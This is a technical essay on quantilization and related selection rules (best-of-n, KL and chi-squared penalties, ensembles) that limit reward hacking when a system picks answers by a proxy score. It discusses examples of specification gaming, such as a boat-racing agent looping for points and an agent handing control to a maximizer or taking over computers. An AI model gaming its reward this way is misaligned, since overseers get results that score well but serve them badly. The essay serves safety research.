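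To see why, suppose a rule makes some answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was, and all the harm lies in that answer. The expected harm then grows by the same factor as the answer's probability, which breaks the limit. For example, a rule that returned answer A in the table half the time would make A 50 times as likely as before, and if only A were harmful, the expected harm would also be 50 times as large. Any rule that keeps the limit however the harm is distributed among the answers must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. The quantilizer gets the highest average score under that restriction by giving the best answer as much probability as allowed, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

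A rule that always returns one particular answer does badly by this standard. Suppose the generator had an even chance of writing each word of a 300-word answer. The answer's base probability is 1/2^300, so a rule that always returns it makes it more than 10^90 times likelier. People who have only checked that the generator's answers are harmless on average know practically nothing about that one answer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that penalizing unusual answers does not solve the problem. A rule that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour still returns a single answer, and its worst-case loss has no limit if every answer has a vanishingly small base probability.

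A designer has reason to prepare for the worst case even though nobody is deliberately placing scoring errors where they do the most harm. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) concede that if the errors fell on answers at random, choosing at random would achieve nothing. But a system that looks for high scores is drawn to answers that score too high, so it picks wrongly scored answers much more often than it would by chance. They compare the situation to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on random lists but slow on certain unlucky ones. Programmers often shuffle the list first because they can't count on it being in random order.

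### When the score can also be too low

Hidden costs can only make an answer worse than its score, but a learned score can also underrate an answer. Carey worked out how this changes the guarantees, treating true value as the proxy score plus an unknown error that averages at least −k over the base distribution. The rule that does best in the worst case depends on how far the error can go in each direction.

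| Limit on the error | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most b points upward, any amount downward | A quantilizer | Its average score − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| At most b points downward, any amount upward | Always the top scorer, or the base distribution | The larger of top score − b and base average − k |
| None in either direction | The base distribution | Base average − k |

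With b = 0, the first row is Taylor's result. If k = 0.5 and q = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected true value is at most 5 points below its average score. If the score can also underrate answers by up to 2 points, that limit rises to 23 points. The proof is the same as before, except that it requires a cost that is never negative, so it uses 2 minus the error. This cost averages at most 2.5 on the base distribution and therefore at most 25 after selection, so true value can be up to 25 − 2 = 23 points below the score. The limit rises because underrated answers can offset badly overrated ones in the base distribution's average error.

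In the second row, no answer can be much worse than its score, so there is little reason for caution. If the top answer scores 80 and no answer is worth more than 5 points less than its score, returning the top scorer guarantees 75. A quantilizer with an average score of 77 guarantees only 72, because every answer it draws from might be overrated by 5 points. Sampling from the base distribution can be better than returning the top scorer when k is very small and the scores are close together. Carey's theorem is worded as though every rule must fall below the guarantees of both these simple rules, which can't be right because the simple rules achieve them. The proof supports the weaker claim in the table, that no rule can guarantee more than the larger of the two.

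The third row counts against any kind of selection. Suppose half the generator's answers are brief and half are detailed, and a selection rule raises the share of brief ones to 60 percent. If brief answers are worth 1,000 points less than their score and detailed ones 1,000 points more, the errors cancel out in the base distribution but average −200 after selection. If the errors are a million points instead, the average is −200,000. Any change to the base distribution, however small, has an unlimited worst-case loss for the same reason, so only imitation is safe.

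This is compatible with Taylor's theorem, which limits harm however wrong the ranking is, because the two results measure the harm in the base distribution differently. In the example, the overrated half of the answers has an expected hidden cost of 500 points per draw, so by Taylor's theorem a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 5,000, a bound too loose to be useful. Carey's assumption is about the net error, which is zero here because the hidden benefits offset the hidden costs, but selection can lose the benefits and keep the costs. MIRI reports this as a known weakness of quantilizers: they behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

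The remedy is to measure only overrating. This means averaging how far the score exceeds true value over a labelled sample from the base distribution, counting underrated answers as zero so that they don't offset overrated ones. If this average is k, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its average score minus k/q, however much the score underrates some answers. The measurement requires labels on the same scale as the score, which Bradley–Terry comparisons alone don't provide.

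### Drawing N answers and keeping m

For single answers, quantilization takes a few lines of code. The code draws N answers from the generator, scores them, keeps the m with the highest scores and returns one of those m at random. This approximates a quantilizer with q = m/N. *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the online forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which is fair for agents that plan over many steps.

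This procedure makes no answer more than N/m times as likely as it is under B. On average, N draws contain N·B(a) copies of answer a, and each copy has at most a 1/m chance of being returned, so the final probability of a is at most N·B(a)/m. The bound on hidden cost therefore also holds exactly for the approximation, with N/m in place of 1/q.

Best-of-n is the case m = 1, so it already has a quantilizer's guarantee on hidden cost, though it makes poorer use of it. Keeping the ratio at 10 and increasing the number of draws raises the average rank of the returned answer:

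| Answers drawn | Answers kept | Largest density ratio | Average percentile of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 90.9 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 92.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 94.6 |
| No limit | Top tenth | 10 | 95.0 |

Best-of-10 falls short because it makes only the very top answers 10 times as likely. Answers at the 90th percentile become just 3.9 times as likely, and 35 percent of the answers it selects rank below that percentile. The 0.1-quantilizer makes every answer in the top tenth 10 times as likely and never returns a lower-ranked one.

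Measured by KL divergence, however, best-of-10 is more cautious than the 0.1-quantilizer. Its divergence is 1.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with log 10 = 2.30 for the quantilizer. Best-of-26 also has a divergence of 2.30, and its average percentile is 96.3, higher than the quantilizer's. But it can make a rare, harmful answer 26 times as likely, while the quantilizer can make it at most 10 times as likely. Which rule looks better depends on the danger being considered, and the density ratio is the right measure when a rare answer could do most of the harm.

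The guarantee covers only one draw. If a user asks a 0.1-quantilizer for five answers and an automatic filter returns the highest-scoring one, the density ratio can reach 50.

The number of samples also limits how small q can be. Getting q = 0.001 requires generating and scoring at least 1,000 answers, and a one-in-a-billion quantilizer is impractical to build this way. A developer can instead train a network to imitate only the top-scoring examples, as Carey did with recordings of people playing three simple games. Such a network learns from a finite sample and imitates it imperfectly, so it only approximates a quantilizer, and the theorem's limit on density ratios no longer applies.

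### How small q should be

A smaller q raises the average score but also raises the possible harm. Suppose the base distribution's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the average overrating is k = 0.5 points. After quantilizing, the average score is 100 − 50q, and the average overrating is 0.5/q points in the worst case.

| q | Average score | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
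|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.1. Lowering q further to 0.01 raises the score by 4.5 points but the possible loss by 45, which returns the guarantee to its level without selection. In this example the best q is √(k/50), so if the reward model overrated by a quarter as much, the best q would be half as large. If the scores are nearly all the same, selection gains almost nothing and q should be 1.

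Other score distributions give a different formula but a similar pattern. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the top tenth averages 17.5 points above the overall mean, the top hundredth 26.7, and the top thousandth 33.7. Each step adds fewer points than the one before but multiplies the worst-case harm by ten.

So q should be chosen based on k, and one source for k is a *generalization bound*, a ceiling on a model's average error on fresh examples from the distribution that supplied its training data. The simplest way to get one is to hold out some labelled answers from the base distribution during training, measure the error on those, and add a margin for sampling variation. This error is much easier to measure than the error on the answers that selection will pick out, which nobody knows in advance. Multiplying the bound by 1/q gives a ceiling on the average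 error on those selected answers.

The case is weakest for rare, serious harm. If people check 1,000 of the generator's answers and find no disasters, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of its answers are disasters. For a 0.1-quantilizer, that limit rises to 3 percent. To show that a 0.1-quantilizer causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 answers, they would need to check about 30,000 of the generator's answers and find no disasters. At q = 0.01, they would need 300,000. They would also have to be able to recognize a disaster. Statistical margins for the average harm, rather than the disaster rate, require some limit on how much harm a single answer can do, and a sample can't provide that limit.

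### Why the very top stays in

Even if the highest scores are the most suspect, discarding them does not lower the limit on hidden cost. Skipping the top 1 percent and drawing from the next 10 percent keeps the density ratio at 10, so the limit stays the same, but the average percentile falls from 95 to 94. Drawing only from the 9 percent that remain in the top tenth raises the density ratio to 11.1, which raises the limit.

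Cutting off the top doesn't improve the worst case, because the harm could just as well be in the answers that remain. A designer who knows only the average overrating has no reason to think the 99.5th percentile is more dangerous than the 95th. The quantilizer protects against wrong scores at the very top by drawing few of its answers from there. With q = 0.1, the top 1 percent of the base distribution supplies a tenth of the output.

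A statistician who knew the exact distributions of true value and error would not need a random draw. They could compute the expected true value at every percentile and always return an answer from the best one, which might well not be the top one. But the calculation can be very sensitive to how common extreme errors are, and that part of the distribution has the least data.

A reward model that outputs its own uncertainty provides something in between. It gives each answer a range of plausible true values, with a probability for each. People can then test it on labelled answers from the base distribution, usually by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer's true value. Once shifted so that it can't be negative, this average can be treated like a hidden cost, which selection multiplies by at most 1/q. The designer can then look for the rule with the best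 worst-case true value among all the possibilities that this limit allows. In small worked examples the best rule is often a quantilizer, but where the model's uncertainty about its highest-rated answers is very high, the best rule leaves them out. The limit does little to rule out low true values for those answers, because the model doesn't give such values a very low probability.

### Decisions in many steps

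An agent that acts many times could quantilize each step or treat the whole sequence of actions as one choice. Suppose an agent decides each day for 20 days whether to pay a supplier. Under its base distribution, it pays with probability 1/2 each day, independently of the other days. Its score is the number of payments. Making all 20 payments would overdraw the account, but the score doesn't include a penalty for that. Under the base distribution, the chance of an overdraft is 1 in 1,048,576.

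If the agent applies a 0.5-quantilizer to each day's decision, it always pays, because paying is the better-scoring half of the options. No single day's action becomes more than twice as likely, but these ratios multiply over 20 days and make the overdraft certain. If the agent instead applies a 0.5-quantilizer to whole 20-day plans, the probability of an overdraft is at most about 1 in 524,000. However, it makes only about 11.8 payments on average, compared with 10 under the base distribution and 20 under the daily quantilizer.

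Quantilizing each step is safe if costs add up, for instance if every payment wastes a little money regardless of the others. The total cost is then at most 1/q times the base's, because the same limit holds for each step. This limit can fail when harm depends on how actions combine. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers do poorly. A designer who assumes that costs add up must be sure that no combination of individually normal actions is dangerous. That assumption clearly fails for text, because harmless words can make up harmful instructions. Quantilizing a language model word by word with q = 0.5 could make a 300-word answer up to 2^300 times more likely, whereas quantilizing complete answers limits the factor to 2.

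Everitt and colleagues studied the problem for an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each one. In *corrupt* states, the reward that the agent observes differs from the true one. They assumed that corrupt states are few. They did not assume that the two rewards never differ by more than a fixed amount, because their examples of real failures violate that assumption. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled and hit the same targets for a high score while losing every race. Some assumption is necessary, since they prove that if rewards can be corrupted arbitrarily, no agent's worst case is more than twice as good as the worst possible.

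Their agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. The cutoff is a level of reward and not a share of probability, which makes the rule a relative of the variant that draws from everything within a margin of the best score. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a fraction f of states are corrupt and at least a fraction 1 − δ of states pass the cutoff, then the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most f/(1 − δ), and the average true reward is at least

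δ·(1 − f/(1 − δ)).

A higher cutoff raises the minimum reward from honest states but leaves fewer of them, so corrupt states can make up a larger share of those the agent chooses from. The best cutoff is δ = 1 − √f, where f is the fraction of states that are corrupt. It guarantees at least (1 − √f)² of the maximum reward per step. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the cutoff is 0.968 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the maximum reward per step. Under the same assumptions, an agent that simply maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all of it.

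How well randomizing protects an agent depends on what it randomizes over. Suppose one action leads to a state whose observed and true rewards are both just under 1, and 99 other actions lead to a single corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random among high-scoring actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that picks at random between the two states does so half the time. Everitt and colleagues raise the same objection to drawing at random from high-scoring *policies* (complete rules for how to act), because many policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Taylor's bound still applies to such a draw, but it only limits the hidden cost to a multiple of the base distribution's own. If many policies in the base distribution pass through the corrupt state, the base's cost is already high and the bound gives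 no protection.

They define a version for environments where the agent can't stay in one place. It groups states by the policies that collect reward from them, then draws a state at random and follows the policy for that state's group. They say this version is impractical because it needs a value estimate for every policy. Its guarantee is also much weaker when agents spend most of their time travelling between rewarding states.

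They tested the simple version in a world of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four tiles had an observed and true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard method that maximizes observed reward, got stuck on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of 0.03 or less. With four 0.9 tiles, the quantilizing agent earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the cutoff. With only one, it earned 0.38 at a cutoff of 0.2 and 0.05 at a cutoff of 0.8. The theory gives a cutoff of 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25, but it assumes that high-reward tiles are plentiful, and in this world nearly all the tiles had a reward of 0.1. Results also varied greatly between runs, as one would expect from an agent that picks a tile at random and stays there, even when it picks the corrupt one.

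Another approach limits how much more time the agent spends in any state than it would under a trusted *reference policy*, which takes the place of the base distribution. Suppose each state carries an unknown penalty, penalties add up over time, and all that anyone knows is that the reference policy's average penalty is at most k. In the worst case, the entire penalty lies in the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. A policy's guarantee is therefore

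average reward − k × (largest ratio of time spent in a state to time spent there under the reference policy).

If the agent's possible states and actions are few enough to list, and it knows where each action leads, linear programming can find the policy with the best guarantee in a reasonable time. This is not fundamentally harder than finding the policy with the highest reward. An agent has to pass through some states to reach others, so it can't divide its time as it likes, and the solution is therefore not a draw from a top fraction. The policy with the best guarantee may also have to choose actions at random, which maximizing reward never requires.

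Penalties are attached to states, so a state has to include whatever makes a combination of actions harmful. In the payment example, a state that records only the date can't represent an overdraft. If it also records the balance, being overdrawn becomes a distinct state, which the reference policy reaches about once in a million runs and the best policy avoids making much more common. For a language-model agent working on a long task, each state might have to include the entire history, and then there would be far too many states to list.

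### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

A more sceptical argument is that quantilization adds nothing to an older safety idea, limiting how much an AI system can output. An optimizer limited to n bits of output chooses among about 2^n strategies. According to the argument, it scores about the same as a quantilizer with q = 1/2^n, give or take a fixed number of bits. So if limiting the output of a very capable system isn't enough to make it safe, quantilizing isn't either.

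The first half of the argument shows that the optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. In a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in 2^n belongs to the top fraction 1/2^n, so the first such strategy is probably within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. Writing down its position takes little more than n bits. With q = 1/1,024, for example, about 10 bits are enough to point to a strategy that the quantilizer might have drawn.

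For the other direction, suppose the base distribution consists of random bit strings that the system carries out as commands. Any particular command of n bits then has a probability of at least about 1/2^n, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 1/2^n must do at least as well as the best command of that length.

The second half depends entirely on the choice of base distribution. "Build a program that maximizes this score and run it" is a short command, so it is fairly common among random strings. But it may be extremely rare in a base distribution that imitates what careful people do when asked for a letter or a travel plan. MIRI gives a similar answer to the worry that a quantilizer might hand its decisions to a maximizer. The quantilizer will avoid this if handing them over is very unlikely under the base distribution.

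The two halves also compare only scores. An optimizer that had to choose from a random list of 2^n draws would be doing best-of-2^n, and would have the same limit on hidden cost as the quantilizer. But an optimizer with a short output can use its few bits for any command that fits, including one that the base distribution would almost never produce, so there is no limit on how much likelier that command becomes.

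Still, the objection is right that a small q does not provide safety by itself. If people would launch a maximizer once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10 million decisions. At q = 10^−9, the upper bound on that probability is 1, so the quantilizer could launch one every time.

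## The case for correcting the score or limiting selection

Designers often know something about where a score goes wrong. They may see that an answer is unlike anything in the training data, or that several reward models disagree about it. They can use this knowledge to lower suspect scores or to decide how hard the system selects, and still return a single winner. A quantilizer boosts a 5,000-word answer as much as a 200-word one if both score in the top fraction, even when its designers know that the reward model overrates length. Hop-Skip-Jump makes plans differ regardless of which differences make the score less reliable.

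Designers of *aspiration-based* agents apply the same reasoning to plans. These agents have a target, such as making 1,000 paperclips, and no reason to exceed it. Many plans usually reach the target, and the designers argue for choosing among them by explicit safety criteria rather than at random. One criterion is how much power or control over resources the agent would have at each step. A random draw is safe only if unsafe plans are rare. If a fifth of the plans that reach the target involve taking over other people's computers, a uniform draw will pick one of them a fifth of the time.

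The objection has less force against a quantilizer, which draws plans in proportion to their base probability. If the base distribution imitates careful people, the chance of drawing such a plan depends on how often they would choose one, not on how many such plans exist. Safety criteria also have problems. Counting the situations an agent could bring about may be intractable, so the designers are looking for approximations. Any such measure is itself a proxy score, and a hard search for plans that do well on it can find the plans it misjudges. The designers present their approach as one possible ingredient of safety, since an agent with a modest target may still come into conflict with people who could switch it off.

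### What a KL penalty allows

For language models, the usual safeguard is a penalty on distance from the base distribution, because reward models are most reliable on answers like those in their training data. The system maximizes

average score − (1/λ) × KL divergence,

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The best rule under this penalty multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

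The KL penalty offers little protection against rare answers. A rule that returns a one-in-a-billion answer 1 percent of the time, and otherwise samples from the base distribution, makes that answer 10 million times more likely. The logarithm of that ratio is only about 16, and the KL divergence gives it a weight of 1 percent. The rule's total KL divergence is therefore 0.15, less than a quarter of best-of-4's.

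The *chi-squared divergence* is the average density ratio after selection, minus 1. It uses the ratio itself where KL divergence uses the logarithm, and for the rule just described it is about 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.30. Other rules that stay within the same limits can make a rare answer far more common than the quantilizer can:

| Limit on the rule | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million answer |
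|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.001 percent |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 9 | 0.3 percent |
| KL divergence at most 2.30 | 20 percent |

KL's weakness matters most when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a reward model might, for every large t, score one answer in t² at least t points too high. When t is one million, it scores one answer in a trillion at least a million points too high. A rule that returns such answers once in 1,000 times raises the average score by at least 1,000 points, at a KL divergence of 0.02. Average true value hardly changes, because the other 999 of every 1,000 answers still come from the base distribution. As t grows and the rule returns these answers more rarely, the gain in score grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no KL penalty is heavy enough to prevent this.

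Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that under heavy-tailed error some rules reach arbitrarily high scores with no more true value than the base model. Under light-tailed error, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal rule achieve arbitrarily high true value. If errors are normal, for example, an error of t points has a frequency of roughly e^(−t²/2). Each such answer therefore adds about t²/2 to the divergence for a gain of t points, and for large t the penalty outweighs the gain. They also adapted a discrete optimization method to measure the tails of existing reward models, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They still expect trouble from future sources of reward, because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

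Scores with an upper limit can't fail in this way. Replacing each score with its percentile in the base distribution, from 0 to 1, imposes such a limit. With λ = 10, the KL-penalized rule then makes no answer more than about 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Its answers average the 90th percentile, compared with the 95th for a 0.1-quantilizer.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared

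Under a chi-squared penalty, the best rule drops every answer that scores below some cutoff and, above it, increases the density ratio linearly with score. For example, each extra 10 points of score might add 1 to the density ratio, whereas a comparable KL penalty would multiply it by 2.7.

A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits the average error after selection, which is at most

√(1 + chi-squared divergence) × root-mean-square error under the base distribution.

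With a divergence of 9 and a root-mean-square error of 2 points, the bound is 6.3 points. It also applies to a 0.1-quantilizer, which has the same divergence. But rare, large errors dominate the root-mean-square error, so it is hard to estimate well from a sample. Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers requires only the average harm.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments, with five training runs per setting, and chi-squared often led to higher true reward. Penalizing changes in how often the agent reached each situation consistently worked better than penalizing changes in its actions. In blood glucose control, for instance, a penalty on situations directly keeps glucose levels close to those under the base policy. These results are for each penalty at its best strength, which a developer could hardly find without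 some access to true reward.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that in bad cases best-of-n loses at least about 0.17·ε·√n of expected true value compared with a good alternative, where ε is the learned score's root-mean-square error on the base distribution. The average error can be small even when the error on a rare kind of answer is large. If all the error falls on a share 3/n of the base distribution, each of those answers can be off by ε·√(n/3). A batch of n draws contains at least one of them more than 95 percent of the time, and best-of-n returns it if the error makes it the top scorer. Drawing a hundred times as many answers therefore makes the loss ten times as large, until it reaches the limits of the scale.

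Their remedy is a version of best-of-n with a chi-squared penalty, which accepts or rejects draws with probabilities that depend on their scores. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Two later papers, also co-authored by Adam Block, describe the drawbacks. They report that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in the 2025 experiments, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. The penalty's practical benefit is therefore protection against choosing n too large, which requires a penalty strength and a bound on squared error.

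### Winning comparisons instead of maximizing value

In one of those later papers, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question the measure of success because people usually supply comparisons, which don't determine how many points an answer is worth. They therefore measure the *win rate*, the chance that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the base distribution, with ties counting half. They also measure the reward model's error by comparisons, as the share ε of pairs of base answers that it misranks.

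By this standard, best-of-n does well. Sriraman and Block compare it with any other rule, including one that knows true value. Up to a constant factor, its win rate falls short by at most

n·ε·log(1/ε) + excess(n / log(1/ε)),

where excess(M) is the total probability that the other rule gives to answers beyond M times their base probability. The first term grows with n because more draws give more chances to pick a misranked answer. The second shrinks because more draws make rare, good answers easier to find. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method limited to drawing answers and reading their scores can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than M·ε + excess(M) at the best M. Best-of-n with the right n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The bad cases for expected value lose their force here, since a terrible answer can lose a comparison only once, however terrible it is.

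Making n too large still hurts, so the paper adds a penalty. The system maximizes average score minus the highest possible score times its own excess(M). The solution is the base distribution restricted to answers scoring in the top 1/M. The system approximates this by drawing N answers and returning one at random from the N/M highest-scoring ones. This is exactly a q-quantilizer with q = 1/M, though Sriraman and Block call it a "top-quantile selector" and cite no work on quantilization. Its shortfall is at most a constant times excess(M) + M·ε + 1/N, so drawing more answers never weakens the guarantee.

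A direct calculation gives a bound without hidden constants. A q-quantilizer's answers beat a fresh draw with probability 1 − q/2 by proxy score, and selection multiplies the share of misranked pairs by at most 1/q. The true win rate is therefore at least

1 − q/2 − ε/q.

If the reward model misranks 0.5 percent of pairs (ε = 0.005), a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a guaranteed win rate of at least 90 percent. For best-of-n, the same argument guarantees at least n/(n + 1) − n·ε, which peaks at 86 percent with n = 13 and drops to 49 percent with n = 100. But even with the best q, the quantilizer's guarantee is 1 − √(2ε), which exceeds 50 percent only if the reward model misranks fewer than one pair in eight.

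These results show what a quantilizer can guarantee when the only labels are comparisons, but they are purely theoretical. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are, so a rule that wins 95 percent of comparisons and causes a disaster in the other 5 percent counts as excellent. Sriraman and Block prove that a low rate of misranking does not limit the loss of expected true value. They also show that the chi-squared version's win-rate shortfall can be larger than that of their version by any factor, so which method is better depends on the measure of success.

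### Tuning how hard to select

*Soft best-of-n* makes the strength of selection adjustable. The system draws n answers and returns one at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score). With β = 0 this is a plain draw from the base distribution, and as β grows it approaches best-of-n. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than

n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−β))

times as likely as before. With β = 3 this is 15.5 for n = 64, and it stays below e³, or about 20, however many answers the system draws. The quantilizer's limit on hidden cost therefore also holds for soft best-of-n, with this factor in place of 1/q.

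Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, tested soft best-of-n on Attaq, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, wrote up to 256 answers per prompt, and another language model judged how harmless the chosen answers were. With ArmoRM 8B, a strong reward model, harder selection raised harmlessness from about 0.5 to above 0.8 on a normalized scale. With the weaker Beaver 7B, best-of-n got worse at large n and a moderate β reduced the decline, but the differences were small, with all scores within a few hundredths of 0.5.

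Their theory partly explains the difference. The bound on best-of-n's loss depends on the largest error on any answer, while the bound for soft best-of-n uses an average that gives large errors extra weight. Smoothing adds a term of log(C)/β, where 1/C is the base probability of the truly best answers. Both bounds multiply the error by √C. If the best answers appear once in a million draws, √C is 1,000, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the bounds are useful only for errors below about 0.001.

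*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best selection strength for a given reward model from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values. It first converts the proxy scores to percentiles. For best-of-n, the density of winners at percentile u changes with n at a relative rate of 1/n + log u. HedgeTune multiplies this rate by the true value at each percentile and averages over the winners. More draws help if the average is positive and hurt if it is negative, so the algorithm looks for the n at which it is zero.

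For instance, suppose answers at percentile u have an average true value of 100u − 60u^15. This rises to about 80 at the 85th percentile and then falls to 40 at the top. Best-of-n averages 46 with one draw, 69 with six and 47 with 100, so HedgeTune would choose six. The same labels could tune a quantilizer, which does better here, averaging 73 with q = 0.27.

Khalaf and colleagues rely on a theorem that expected true value has at most one peak or trough as n varies. As worded, the theorem covers any bounded true value, which is too broad. A reward model might overrate most of the top few percent of answers but be right about the very best. Suppose true value is 50u − 40u^30 + 90u^3000, where u is an answer's percentile rank under the reward model, scaled from 0 to 1. Best-of-n then averages 36 at n = 6, 21 at n = 150 and 79 at n = 10,000. A search for a point where the curve's slope is zero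 could stop at the lower peak or the trough. Plotting the whole curve is safer and can be done with the same labels.

Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments, both with small models:

- In a synthetic test, Pythia-1.4B wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt that asked for a summary, and a reward model of the same size scored them. The team defined true value as equal to this score, except at the top of the range, where true value fell as the score rose. With the wrong scores confined to the top 5 percent of answers, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10 percent more true value than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards.
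- In a more realistic test, AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true values. Proxy models with 44 million parameters learned from 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, in some runs with 25 percent of the labels flipped. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true value rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. Where a proxy was at odds with true value throughout, the best setting was no selection at all.

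HedgeTune needs true reward values from people, a stronger model or an automatic check, and its tuning is only as good as those values. Quantilization's limit on density ratios holds for any q without such labels, but a designer still needs them to choose a good q.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. It closely approximates the KL-penalized rule, which a language model can't sample from exactly because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer. At equal average score, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 higher than that of the KL-penalized rule. Best-of-Poisson also caps the density ratio, which a limit on KL divergence alone does not. If it draws 10 answers on average, no answer becomes more than 10 times as likely as before.

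### Lowering the score of unfamiliar answers

A tuned strength applies to all answers alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal features, before it outputs a score. The team trained a second, smaller network to predict these features on ordinary answers from the generator. It predicts well on answers like those and badly on unusual ones, so its squared prediction error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. The corrected score is

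proxy score − λ × prediction error,

and the system returns the answer for which this is highest. The extra computation costs about as much as scoring the answers a second time.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model called OASST scored them. The predictor had seen only answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The team also tested it on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any n, followed by the percentage at n = 512:

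| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Proxy score minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, however, the system did best when it selected by the penalty alone, which meant returning the most typical-looking answer, and adding the proxy score made results worse. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity predicts error, but weaker evidence that subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity repairs a bad score.

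The penalty may partly detect formatting. In one example, a wrong answer about pounds of laundry ranked first of 1,000 by proxy score and 996th after the correction. It was long and detailed but left out the required marker before the final number. A short, correct and properly formatted answer to another question moved from 976th to first. Strict formatting rules make correct answers look alike. A good poem or business plan may be unusual, so it is less clear what familiarity would predict for those tasks.

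The predictor also has to be good, but not too good. Larger predictors roughly halved the prediction error, but final accuracy at the largest n was 1 to 4 points lower, apparently because they could also predict the features of unusual answers. Final accuracy was 74.9 percent when the predictor predicted a random network's features, compared with 81.0 percent when it predicted the reward model's features at the same penalty strength.

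Caution needs access to the reward model's internal features, a second network and a value of λ, none of which a quantilizer requires. Caution's theoretical guarantee covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards. Its penalty can't correct errors the reward model makes on ordinary answers, such as a constant preference for flattery. But a designer could rank answers by the corrected score and then quantilize. The quantilizer's limit on hidden harm would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the ranking.

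### Averaging several reward models

An *ensemble* of reward models is another way to correct the score. If the members make different mistakes, an answer that one member overrates gets a lower score from the others. The simplest ensemble averages their scores. A more pessimistic one takes the lowest score or subtracts a penalty for disagreement.

How much averaging helps depends on how closely the errors agree. If each of J members has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the average score has an error variance of

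σ² × (1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, four members reduce the variance to 62.5 percent of σ², as much as 1.6 independent members would. A hundred members reduce it only to 50.5 percent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that panels of four actual reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles worked better if their members already differed before being trained on preferences. Even then, all the members missed some of the same failures.

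Averaging an ensemble's scores doesn't cancel errors that all its members share, and these errors don't show up as disagreement. If every member gives 20 extra points to confident-sounding answers, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were 20 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these two cases. A penalty for disagreement therefore acts on errors that averaging already reduces and misses the shared errors that selection can still exploit. Exposing a shared error requires outside evidence of quality, such as a calculator's result or a person's fact-check.

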